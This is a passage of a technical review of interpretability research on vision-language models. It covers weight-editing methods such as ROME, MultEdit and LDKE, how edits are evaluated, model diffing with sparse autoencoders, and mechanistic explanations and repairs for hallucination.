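Unlike steering, editing a model's weights affects every later run, so developers would like to use it to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining. Some researchers also treat successful edits as evidence of where a model stores facts. For example, if changing one matrix makes LLaVA place a building in a different city, they might infer that the matrix stored the city's name.

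### An MLP as a memory

Much of this work treats an MLP as a lookup table. The MLP's second matrix, W, turns a vector of neuron activations, k, into the vector z that the MLP adds to the residual stream:

z = W · k

W turns a vector k, which researchers call the key, into a vector z, which they call the value. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, W contains about 45 million numbers. Suppose k is the key at the word "building" when the picture shows the Space Needle. If W turns this key into a value that makes "Seattle" more likely, then W connects the building to its city, and changing the value W returns for this key should change the answer.

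*Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same memory in terms of individual neurons. Each neuron has a key, stored in the MLP's first matrix, and a value, which is the neuron's output vector. On this view, a researcher can also add a fact by adding neurons.

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues made the idea influential in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used causal tracing on text-only GPT models and found that middle-layer MLPs seemed to matter most when a model recalled a fact. Their editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix of one such MLP so that it returns a new value for the fact's subject. ROME edits one fact at a time, while its successor, MEMIT, can edit many together.

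Basu and colleagues adapted this approach to LLaVA after their own tracing had pointed to the MLPs in layers 1 to 4. They call their method MultEdit.

### Calculating the new matrix

MultEdit takes the key k at the last token of the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". It then uses gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output at that position until the model gives the new answer a high probability. This adjusted output is the new value, z*.

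The next step is to find a matrix W that returns something close to z* for this key but differs little from the original matrix W₀. MultEdit minimises

L(W) = |W·k − z*|² + λ·|W − W₀|²

The first term penalises a wrong output for the key. The second penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets the balance between the two. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero. Dropping a factor of 2, this gives

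(W·k − z*)·kᵀ + λ·(W − W₀) = 0

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, so a column vector multiplied by kᵀ is a matrix. Rearranging shows that the change W − W₀ must have the form u·kᵀ for some vector u. Substituting W = W₀ + u·kᵀ into the equation gives

λ·u = z* − W₀·k − u·(kᵀk)

and therefore u = (z* − W₀·k) / (kᵀk + λ). The edited matrix is

W = W₀ + (z* − W₀·k)·kᵀ / (kᵀk + λ)

The formula also predicts side effects. For any other input x, the output changes by u·(kᵀx), so the size of the change depends on the dot product of x with the edited key.

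In a small example, the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands. W₀ is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and k = (1, 0), z* = (0, 1) and λ = 0.25. Then z* − W₀·k = (−1, 1) and kᵀk + λ = 1.25, so u = (−0.8, 0.8). The edited matrix has the rows (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 1).

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
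| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.8) |

The output for the edited key moves 80% of the way to its target, and a smaller λ would bring it closer. The input (0, 1) is at right angles to the key, so its output stays the same. The input (1, 1) overlaps with the key, so its output shifts by exactly as much as the key's, even though the edit didn't target it.

ROME requires the matrix to return z* exactly and limits side effects by choosing the change that least disturbs the outputs for a large sample of other keys. MultEdit's penalty, by contrast, treats all directions alike, whether or not other facts depend on them.

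### From a successful edit to a claim about storage

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and brands. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and was 0.76 on paraphrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. They also inserted facts about rare landmarks, after which the right answer had an average probability of 0.83 on the edited questions and 0.79 on paraphrases. They edited only one matrix each time, and layer 2 gave the best results.

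It is natural to combine these results with the earlier tracing.

1. Tracing indicates that LLaVA relies on its early MLPs when it answers factual questions about pictures.
2. Changing one early MLP changes the answer to such a question and leaves most other answers alone.
3. Therefore, the early MLPs store the facts.

A successful edit does not show where knowledge was stored. The derivation shows that the formula works for any starting matrix, even a random one, so it can write an association into a matrix that held nothing relevant. The edit will succeed if some output at that position can make the model give the new answer. Basu and colleagues chose these landmarks because VLMs tend to have little knowledge of them, yet MultEdit worked about as well as it did for famous places. If LLaVA had not stored a landmark's location, the edit cannot have shown where that fact was stored.

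Peter Hase and colleagues tested the inference on a text-only language model in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared the strength of the tracing effect at each layer with how well they could edit the same fact there. The tracing results hardly predicted which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little effect. Tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer, and these may not be in the same places where an edit can override it.

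The evidence from LLaVA is more favourable to the storage claim. Basu and colleagues found that edits to the early MLPs worked better than edits to middle or later ones, as their tracing would suggest. But edits to the other layers also had some success, which they compare to Hase's result.

The advantage of early layers could also have a different cause. Basu and colleagues made every edit at the words that refer to the picture, and attention seems to carry information from there to the end of the question in layers 16 and 17. A change in a later layer may come too late for attention to carry it. An early change also passes through more layers that can turn it into an answer. Layer 2 could therefore be the best place to write a fact even if LLaVA normally retrieves it somewhere else.

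### Edits in the other half of the network

A more recent editing method never touches the early layers. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, apply the logit lens just before and just after each MLP, at the last token of the prompt, and calculate a score:

c = log p_after(new answer) − log p_before(new answer)

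LDKE edits the highest-scoring MLPs in the second half of the backbone. In tests on Gemma3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B, the models gave the new answer to 95% to 98% of the edited questions. If a successful edit showed where a model stores a fact, these models would store facts in late layers, while LLaVA would store them near the start. That is possible, since the models differ, but a simpler explanation is that edits can succeed in many places. The score also measures which MLPs already favour the *new* answer, so it does not locate the old fact.

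Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the layers. The last column gives the share of unrelated questions about the edited picture whose answers stayed the same.

| Layers edited | Edited question | Related questions | Unrelated questions, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8% | 70.9% | 19.8% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2% | 75.0% | 17.4% |
| Chosen by the score c | 96.0% | 76.3% | 19.7% |

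Causal tracing made almost no difference to answers to the edited question but improved answers to related questions by about four points. This suggests that tracing helps a little in predicting how far an edit will spread, but hardly at all in predicting whether it will work. The paper labels this comparison as Gemma3, but the first row is identical to the results it reports elsewhere for InternVL3.5, so it is unclear which model the figures are for.

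A more decisive experiment would try to remove facts already stored in the model. Suppose a researcher erased the link between the Space Needle and Seattle from layer 2 of LLaVA. If that layer stores the fact, the model should no longer be able to place the building in Seattle, either from any photograph of it or from a question that only names it. An equally large change in another layer should do much less harm. If LLaVA could still answer the text-only question, layer 2 might only help to connect the picture to a fact stored elsewhere.

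Repeating Hase's analysis on a VLM, one fact at a time, would also help. If editing layer 2 works best on average, that could reflect how information flows through the model in general. But if facts were easiest to edit in the layer where their traces are strongest, layer 2 for some and layer 4 for others, the traces would contain information about individual facts. The researcher would need to keep the size of the weight change the same and compare only layers from which the change can still affect the answer.

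### Measuring the success of an edit

In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) adapted three standard measures to VLMs. Let f be the model before the edit and f′ the model after it. The edit is meant to make f′ answer y to question q about image i.

- Reliability is the share of edits for which f′(i, q) = y.
- Generality is the share of equivalent inputs that also get the new answer. Researchers test it by rephrasing the question or by using another picture of the same thing.
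- Locality is the share of unrelated inputs x for which f′(x) = f(x). Researchers measure it separately for text-only questions and for questions with pictures.

Locality only compares the model's answers before and after the edit, so a wrong answer that the edit leaves unchanged counts as a success.

Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MMEdit around these measures, using a language model to rephrase questions and an image generator to make new pictures. They tested MEND, which trains a separate network to turn the gradients of ordinary fine-tuning into a weight change. MEND's reliability on BLIP-2 was 99.4% when it edited the language module but 65.2% when it edited the vision module.

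Generality and locality often conflict. The dot product kᵀx should be large for every equivalent input and close to zero for everything else, but the model's activations may not separate the two groups. In BLIP-2, Gu and colleagues compared the last-token activation for each edited question with the activations for other questions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.75 for related questions and 0.68 for unrelated questions about the same picture. An edit that affects the related questions will therefore tend to affect the unrelated ones too.

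LDKE tries to solve this with a gate. A small trained network transforms the activations so that the two averages become 0.70 and 0.30. If a new question's similarity to the edited one is at least 0.5, the model uses the edited weights, and otherwise it uses the originals. The gate improves locality without making the weight change more precise, and the model has to keep both versions of the weights.

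### How edits fail in 2026

Gu and colleagues compared editing methods on VLKEB, a large benchmark for VLMs, and the table shows three of them. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training of the backbone's late layers on the new answer. A one-step question requires the model to combine the edited fact with another fact. For example, if an edit changed a pictured building's location from Seattle to Chicago, the question might ask which state the building is in.

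| Model | Method | Reliability | Generality, other pictures | Locality, picture questions | One-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 33.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | MEND | 97.6% | 95.4% | 90.4% | 37.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | LDKE | 96.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 45.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 99.3% | 18.3% | 1.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MEND | 96.4% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 9.1% |
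| InternVL3.5-8B | LDKE | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 18.6% |

The best methods can reliably change an answer, but the models still get most questions that depend on the change wrong. Weight editing may not be the only cause. Gu and colleagues also tested IKE, which leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. With IKE, Gemma3 scored 43.9% on one-step questions and InternVL3.5 scored 13.7%. The models often failed even with the new fact in the prompt, so they may have lacked the other fact needed for the answer or been unable to combine the two.

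The high locality scores also depend on which questions count as unrelated to the edit. On FGVEdit, a benchmark that asks about other details of the edited picture, LDKE preserved the original answer for 65.2% of questions in Gemma3 and only 23.5% in InternVL3.5. Since any question the gate sends to the original weights should get its original answer, the gate must have wrongly sent at least three-quarters of the InternVL3.5 questions to the edited weights.

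An edit can still fail on other pictures of the same thing. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a layer of Gemma3's image encoder instead of its backbone, the model gave the new answer for 90.3% of the edited pictures but only 34.8% of the alternative ones. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) suggests that this can happen because an edit based on one example becomes tied to incidental details, such as the background. In the formula's terms, another photograph may produce a key that overlaps too little with the edited key.

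The paper's remedy, ASAM, slightly changes the vectors for the picture and question in the directions most likely to break the edit, then trains the edited layer to treat all these versions alike. Adding ASAM to WISE, an existing memory-based method, raised BLIP-2's generality on question answering from 84.8% to 94.0%, but in a test on LLaVA, generality rose only from 64.0% to 64.7%. Text-only locality is not enough, because after an edit with WISE, BLIP-2 kept all of its answers to unrelated text questions but only 9.0% of its answers to unrelated questions with pictures.

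Making many edits in sequence is harder still. *Beyond Binary Edits* reports that the reliability of WISE on BLIP-2 fell from 99.0% after one edit to 64.3% after 10 and 48.6% after 100. ASAM raised reliability after 100 edits only to 51.2%. LDKE's reliability dropped almost to zero after 10 edits.

The two-number example shows how later edits can damage earlier ones. After the first edit, the output for (1, 1) was (0.2, 1.8). Suppose the researcher tries to restore that output to its original value with a second edit, again with λ = 0.25. The output becomes about (0.91, 1.09), which is close to the target. But the output for the first key, (1, 0), changes from (0.2, 0.8) to about (0.56, 0.44), so the repair undoes almost half of the first edit. The repair also changes the output for (0, 1), which the first edit had not affected.

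Gu and colleagues identify a further problem specific to methods like LDKE and MEND, which is that each edit moves the model further from the original weights their editing networks learned to modify. LiveEdit, which is designed for sequences of edits, avoids much of the damage by creating a small module for each edit and choosing which modules to use for each question. Its performance stayed nearly constant over 100 edits.

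### Comparing a model before and after training

Training on images changes far more weights than any of these edits does. Comparing the weights before and after training would produce billions of differences without showing what they do. Researchers have instead compared activations, or features derived from them.

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues did this in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) with a LLaVA model that could already process images. They fine-tuned it on descriptions that emphasised places, colours or sentiments. For a word such as "person", they collected activations from many images and grouped them into 20 clusters, separately for the original and fine-tuned models. They called the average of each cluster a concept and used the logit lens to read it as words.

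Training on places refined some concepts and replaced others. Before this training, one concept for "person" matched words such as "player" and "tennis". Afterwards, one concept matched "library" and "school", and another matched "ocean" and "surf".

The researchers also tried to reproduce the new concepts without using the fine-tuned weights. For the images in each original cluster, they averaged the change in activation and added it to the original concept:

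shifted concept = original concept + average of (activation after − activation before)

Most shifted concepts shared more words with the fine-tuned model's concepts than the original concepts did. However, part of this result follows from how the shift is calculated. The original concept is the average activation of its cluster before fine-tuning, so adding the average change gives the average activation of the same images after fine-tuning. A close match therefore shows that images the model grouped together before fine-tuning still belong together afterwards, not that fine-tuning made one simple change to each concept.

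In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took existing sparse autoencoders for three text-only language models and trained them further on activations from VLMs built from those models (LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B). They used activations only from text positions, where the backbone combines the question with information from the image. Each feature kept its number during this training, so they could compare its direction before and after.

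A feature counted as adapted if it was active on visual questions and its direction was among the 25% that had rotated most. About 5% of features qualified in LLaVA-MORE, 13% in InternVL3.5 and 20% in PaliGemma 2. These figures do not measure how much of a language model changes when it learns to process images, because the rule caps the share at 25% and a different cut-off would have given different figures. Some of the rotation may also come from training the SAE on new text.

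The stronger evidence comes from removing features. Batra and colleagues selected adapted features that were especially active on questions about spatial relations. They then removed each feature's direction v from the text positions in every layer:

y → y − (y · v) · v

Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, on the spatial questions that activated it most. Accuracy on general visual questions changed by at most 1.5 points. In PaliGemma 2, removing randomly chosen features lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points.

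The comparison with the text-only model also helped find these features. When the researchers skipped it and chose PaliGemma 2 features only by how active they were on spatial questions, removing those features lowered general accuracy by about 26 points. When they trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch, its top spatial features had almost no effect.

To find out when PaliGemma 2 began to depend on the spatial features, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of the model. Accuracy fell by an average of about 3 points in the earlier version and 12 in the later one. Removing the feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy by 2 points before the final stage of training and by 31 afterwards, while removing the one for "ahead of" lowered it by 10 points in both versions.

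The researchers conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired most of these spatial features through multimodal training instead of inheriting them from its language model. The experiment supports a narrower claim because the earlier version was already a VLM, with an image encoder and a projector, and the comparison covers only the later training. The researchers also found the features in the later version and ranked them by their effect there. The earlier version might have represented the same relations in slightly different directions, in which case removing the later version's directions would have done it little harm. Training a separate SAE on the earlier version and repeating the search would test this.

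### Reversing weights linked to unsafe content

Researchers have also edited weights to change a model's associations with whole categories of content. D’Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues did this mainly with CLIP in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* (2026). Each example they used paired a harmless picture and its caption with versions of both that contained violence, nudity or other unsafe material.

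Their method, UWM, has three steps.

1. It estimates how strongly each weight contributes to the flow of activations for safe and for unsafe inputs.
2. It selects a small group of weights with the highest ratio of unsafe to safe scores in each chosen layer.
3. It multiplies these weights by −1, which reverses their effect.

D'Incà and colleagues counted CLIP as safe on a set of four only if it preferred the harmless match for every picture and caption, including the unsafe ones. CLIP passed on 1.2% of the sets before the edit and 4.5% afterwards. Its average accuracy on 17 image classification tests fell from 72.7% to 61.3%. Safe-CLIP, a version other researchers fine-tuned for safety, passed on 6.4% of the sets, but its accuracy was only 54.2%. It had also become worse at matching harmless captions to harmless pictures.

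General damage to the model probably does not explain the improvement. A method that removed weights according to their gradients lowered CLIP's accuracy much further, to 43.3%, but reached a safety score of only 1.6%. UWM therefore seems to find weights with some special connection to unsafe content, but reversing them also harms unrelated abilities.

The researchers then edited the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-13B and asked the model to caption unsafe pictures. They repeated the test with Safe-CLIP as the encoder. A higher METEOR score means a caption matches the reference captions more closely.

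| Image encoder | Unsafe captions | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7% | 0.26 |
| Original with UWM | 21.9% | 0.23 |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 0.26 |
| Safe-CLIP with UWM | 3.5% | 0.24 |

Safe-CLIP reduced unsafe captions far more than UWM, without lowering the METEOR score. Neither method changed LLaVA's backbone, so any unsafe associations the backbone had learned from text remained. D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that a single weight may encode several kinds of knowledge, which makes it hard to isolate the unsafe weights in a large model.

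## Why a model describes what is not in the picture

VLMs commonly make an error called hallucination, in which they describe something that is not in the picture. For example, a VLM may call a blue banana yellow, or mention a fork when the picture shows only an empty plate. Researchers have studied hallucination with probing, ablation, patching and steering, and many who propose an explanation for it also propose a way to reduce it.

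### Four explanations for one wrong word

Suppose a model receives a picture of a blue banana and writes "It is bright yellow". At least four things could have gone wrong.

- The encoder missed the detail. The visual tokens are nearly the same as they would be for a yellow banana.
- The encoder recorded the detail, but the backbone did not pass it on. The visual tokens contain "blue", but no attention head brings it to the position where the model chooses the colour.
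- Prior knowledge overrode the detail. Information about the blue arrives, but the model's knowledge that bananas are yellow outweighs it.
- The output stage favoured a common phrase. The model had already written "bright", and "yellow" often follows that word, whatever the object.

The table gives one experiment for each pair of explanations.

| Pair | Experiment | Result if the first is right | Result if the second is right |
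|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, or not passed on | Probe the encoder's output for the colour | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
| Missed, or overridden | Show a mug, which has no usual colour, in the same blue | Still wrong | Correct |
| Missed, or common phrase | Ask for the colour in one word | Still wrong | Correct |
| Not passed on, or overridden | Compare the logits of "blue" and "yellow" for a blue and a yellow banana | Same gap for both pictures | Smaller lead for "yellow" with the blue banana |
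| Not passed on, or common phrase | Remove "bright" from the reply | Still wrong | Correct |
| Overridden, or common phrase | Keep "bright" and show the blue mug | Correct | Still wrong |

Comparing the logits works because a detail in the picture can affect the output only if information about it reaches the final position. If the logit for "yellow" exceeds the logit for "blue" by less when the pictured banana is blue, at least some of the color information has reached that position.

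The results may be less clear in practice, since an error can have several causes. For example, the researchers blamed both the encoder and the backbone when Gemma-3-4B miscounted the fingers on the six-fingered hand.

### Redrawing the picture from its visual tokens

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a VLM keeps a picture's details by trying to redraw the picture from the VLM's visual tokens. They took these tokens from the last layer of the backbone and fed them through a small trained network into an image generator. The original pictures showed animals with an abnormal number of legs, which the three VLMs they tested almost never counted correctly.

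The researchers trained the network and the generator only on ordinary photographs, so the generator would probably have drawn a normal animal if the visual tokens had not recorded an extra leg. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the abnormal number in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. The generator did lose fine textures.

This is strong evidence that the encoder captured the extra leg. That information may still not have affected the answer, because the residual stream could have carried it through the whole backbone without any head using it. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether the backbone failed to pass the detail on or prior knowledge overrode it.

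*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* compares ten VLMs' right and wrong answers about recoloured objects. For each picture, the researchers measured how much the model's activations differed from those for the same object in its usual colour. If weak encoding caused the errors, this difference would be smaller when the model was wrong. Depending on the model, the average difference for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for wrong ones, and neither was consistently larger. Probes for the colour also had nearly the same confidence in both groups.

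The paper concludes that the errors arise when the model weighs the picture against its prior knowledge. Part of its evidence is that the gap between the two colours' final logits predicted the success rates of seven models (rank correlation 0.85), while the strength of encoding did not (0.20). But the paper counts an answer as correct when the pictured colour has the higher final logit, so the gap and the success rate measure almost the same thing. They would be correlated even if the errors came from a failure to pass the colour on.

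### Choosing between the picture and prior knowledge

Li, Li and colleagues also built WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. Each question has one answer that fits the picture and another that fits common knowledge. The model gets each question twice, once when told to consider only the picture and once when told to ignore it. It passes only if it ranks the answer that fits the instruction higher both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, and a model that always followed the picture would never pass.

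Six VLMs passed an average of 14.7% of these tests. They tended to follow the picture on colour and size, but relied on prior knowledge for settings, counts and weights. The researchers also replaced each picture with a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by desert."

| Instruction | Success with a picture | Success with a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignore it | 68.9% | 69.5% |

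The models could ignore a picture about as well as a sentence, but they were much worse at following a picture than a sentence. Part of the difference may come from the task, because the sentence states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the picture.

To find the layers involved, the researchers first fine-tuned the models to follow both instructions, which raised the average pass rate to 52.7%. They then copied attention outputs at the last position between runs with different instructions. In all six models, the largest effects came from a band of layers in the middle or upper backbone. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, copying these outputs in layers 13 to 18 could switch the answer from one based on the picture to one based on prior knowledge.

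The two runs had the same picture and question, so this experiment shows where the instruction takes effect. Ordinary false descriptions occur without any instruction to ignore the picture and may arise in different layers.

Finally, the researchers trained a steering vector u of length 1 and used it to change the residual stream at the last position:

h → h − (u · h)·u + c·u

The intervention replaces the activation's component along u with a constant c. One value of c makes the model favour the picture, and another makes it favour prior knowledge. In the original models, without any instruction, intervening along u raised the pass rate from 14.7% to 37.7%, while using a random vector lowered it to 5.9%. One direction can therefore control much of the choice between the two, but the researchers trained it for that purpose and do not claim that the original models already used it.

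### A few per cent of the attention heads

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* traces the choice between an object's pictured colour and its usual colour to individual heads in five VLMs. When the researchers asked for the pictured colour of a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, the models were right at least 86% of the time. When they asked for its usual colour, accuracy was 17.7% to 55.7%, because the models often named the colour in the picture.

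Patching between the two questions singled out 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, some of which promoted the switch between the two answers while others opposed it. The researchers then set the promoting heads, 8 to 24 per model, to zero. In 68% to 96% of the cases where a model had correctly given the usual colour, it now gave the pictured one. The same ablation changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of correct answers about the picture.

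The paper concludes that these models follow the picture by default and need a few heads to override it with prior knowledge. A second test, with pictures such as a snowplough clearing sand, showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Ablation changed 38% to 59% of answers from prior knowledge and 4% to 14% of answers about the picture, but each model had only 17 to 33 suitable pictures. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues also found a small set of heads that mediates conflicts between the picture and prior knowledge, and used them to steer the model.

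The ablation in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* explains how a model overrides the picture when it should. The paper analyzes only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, so its analysis includes no false descriptions. To test whether the same heads cause false descriptions, a researcher could ablate them in cases where a model calls a blue banana yellow. If the heads are responsible, the answer should change to "blue".

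Whether a model follows the picture by default may also depend on the property. Li, Li and colleagues found that models tend to follow the picture on colour, which agrees with the result from *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, but tend to follow prior knowledge on counts. The heads that handle colour conflicts may therefore not explain why a model describes a five-legged horse as having four legs.

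### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

Liu et al. use the phrase "seeing but not believing" for cases where a VLM attends to the evidence but still gets the answer wrong. They used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, the marked part received more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

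In one example from Liu et al., a model wrongly connected the brand name "logitech" with "nano receiver". They suggest that the two often appear together in training text, which may explain the error. Replacing the brand name in the picture with an unfamiliar one would test this explanation.

Attention to the right part of an image does not show that the model read what was there. The visual tokens might not encode small print accurately, or the heads that attend to them might copy something else.

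Liu et al.'s repair takes the layers whose attention best matches the marked regions and uses their attention to darken the rest of each new image:

new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5·m) · old pixel

Here m is the smoothed attention at that point, from 0 to 1. Eight VLMs were an average of 5.7 percentage points more accurate with the darkened images on questions about text in documents and photographs.

Darkening an image changes what the encoder receives, so the repair may work by producing better visual tokens rather than by helping the models use evidence they had already found. For four of the eight VLMs, Liu et al. had to take the attention from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of memory problems. These four include LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had the largest gain (from 38.5% to 49.6%), so that gain is not evidence that LLaVA-NeXT itself had found the right region.

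### Does a successful repair identify the cause?

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) based a repair on activation patching. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether objects were present in 500 photographs, added noise to each photograph, and restored the original activations of one kind of component at a time. Attention outputs at the last position in the middle layers had a particularly strong effect on the probability of "yes". The effects of the MLPs moved from the object's visual tokens in early layers to the word naming the object in middle layers, and then to the last position.

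The researchers suspected that later layers lose some of this information. Their repair, called IRI, therefore adds outputs from three influential layers to the outputs of later ones:

a(l) → a(l) + λ · Σ r_k · a(k), summed over chosen layers k before l

The weight r_k is the layer's recovery score from the patching experiment. IRI then scales the result back to its original length and treats MLP outputs the same way.

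The table compares IRI with four earlier repairs on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy is for the hardest version of POPE, a test that uses yes/no questions about whether an object is present. CHAIR measures how often a model mentions absent objects in its descriptions, so lower is better.

| Repair | Problem it is meant to correct | POPE accuracy | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.0% | 52.8 |
| VCD | Reliance on prior knowledge | 80.9% | 51.0 |
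| OPERA | Too much trust in a few earlier tokens during writing | 81.2% | 45.6 |
| PAI | Bias towards language over the image | 83.2% | 38.3 |
| VTI | Unstable visual features | 82.6% | 36.9 |
| IRI | Loss of object information in later layers | 85.2% | 34.6 |

IRI did best, and the model still mentioned about as many of the objects that were present as before. Every repair reduced the errors, although their developers were targeting different causes. If a repair's success confirmed the cause it targeted, all of these causes would be confirmed. They could all be real, but there is a simpler explanation.

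Suppose that the gap between the logits of "blue" and "yellow" is

gap = g·e − p − q

Here e is how strongly the visual tokens record the blue, and g is how much of that evidence reaches the final position. p is the push towards "yellow" from knowledge about bananas, and q is the push from a common phrase. The model answers "blue" if the gap is positive. The table starts with a correct answer, introduces one fault at a time and then applies a repair that doubles g.

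| Fault | e | g | p | q | Gap | Gap after doubling g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Weak encoding | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Evidence not passed on | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong prior knowledge | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Common phrase | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The repair corrects all four errors, although only one of them came from a low g, so its success does not show what caused an error. Similarly, paracetamol lowers a fever whether influenza, malaria or an infected tooth caused it, so a drop in temperature shows that the drug works on fevers but not which illness the patient has.

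If a repair that only strengthens existing visual evidence succeeds, it still rules out the possibility that there was no evidence, because doubling g would change nothing if e were zero.

IRI's control experiments give fairly little evidence about the cause. Using only the first ten layers removed the benefit, so the choice of layers matters. But accuracy without the recovery scores as weights was still 84.4%, less than one point below the full method. The patching experiment also traced correct answers about objects that were present. The false answers about absent objects, which the repair is meant to prevent, could come from a different mechanism.

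A repair may also work best at a different layer from the one where the fault becomes visible. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that steering InternVL2 at the layer where the pictured colour overtakes the usual one improved accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Steering at layer 3 improved it by up to 3.8 percentage points, a net gain of 11 correct answers across 293 pictures.

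*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) questions how far benchmark scores reflect reliance on the picture, so a model with a higher score may not be using the picture better.

A more specific intervention can give better evidence. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) identifies visual tokens that decode to words supporting the usual but wrong answer. Masking them improved accuracy more than masking random tokens in a matched control, on all five tasks and in both models. This is evidence that those tokens contribute to the errors. It also suggests that prior knowledge can influence an answer through the visual tokens, which makes its influence harder to distinguish from a failure to record the visual detail.

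### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, can also make a VLM better at answering questions about pictures. Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way in four simulated environments (*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, 2026). In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1%. Its accuracy also rose by up to about 11 points on questions about images from the environments, such as how many holes there were. Fine-tuning on expert moves did not improve these answers.

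The researchers tested probes throughout training. In FrozenLake, a probe for the number of holes stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% accurate on the encoder's output. In layer 17 of the backbone, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. The training therefore seems to have improved the backbone's processing more than the encoder's, although the researchers point out that the encoder's activations could have changed without affecting the probe.

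After training, the model also attended slightly more to the picture. A visual token received 0.358 times as much attention as the average token, up from 0.340.

To test whether attention could explain the better answers, the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of visual tokens in the second half of the original model's layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other three environments. The FrozenLake percentages are consistent with a test of 180 questions, which would mean nine more correct answers.

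This supports the idea that greater attention to the picture contributed to the improvement, but reinforcement learning increased attention per visual token by only about 5%. When the researchers trained the added constant instead of fixing it, it increased that attention by 54% in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. A large artificial increase can improve the answers even if the small increase from reinforcement learning explains little of what the model learned. As with the repairs, the extra attention could also compensate for weak encoding or strong prior knowledge.

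### Explaining a single wrong answer

Most of these results are averages over many pictures, so they don't explain why a model called one particular banana yellow. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, come closer to explaining individual answers by running a series of tests on each question. The questions are about facts related to something in the picture, such as the country where a building stands.

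1. Does the model recognise the building? It must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones.
2. If it does, does it answer the original question correctly?
3. If not, does it answer correctly when the question names the building?

If the model answers correctly only when the question names the building, it has the fact but cannot retrieve it from the picture. If it fails both times, the researchers label the fact unknown. To create examples of missing visual evidence, they also degraded pictures until the model stopped recognising what was in them.

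Probes trained on these labels could predict the type of failure, with varying success, before the model began to answer. Choosing a repair to match the prediction raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. Matching repairs to failures is better than using the same repair for every question, but Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues warn against treating their labels as the true causes, because a model might fail to retrieve a fact for several reasons that would all get the same label.

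*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits every attention head's output exactly into the part copied from visual tokens and the part copied from text tokens. For each word the model writes, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the word's log-probability. If the model is about to write "yellow", a head's visual part might contribute −0.3 and its text part +0.5. The method weakens the text part in selected heads where the two conflict, and it reduced hallucination on five benchmarks. However, the text part can include information from the picture that reaches the answer through the words of the question, so it is not purely prior knowledge. The estimates also only approximate the effect of removing a part completely.

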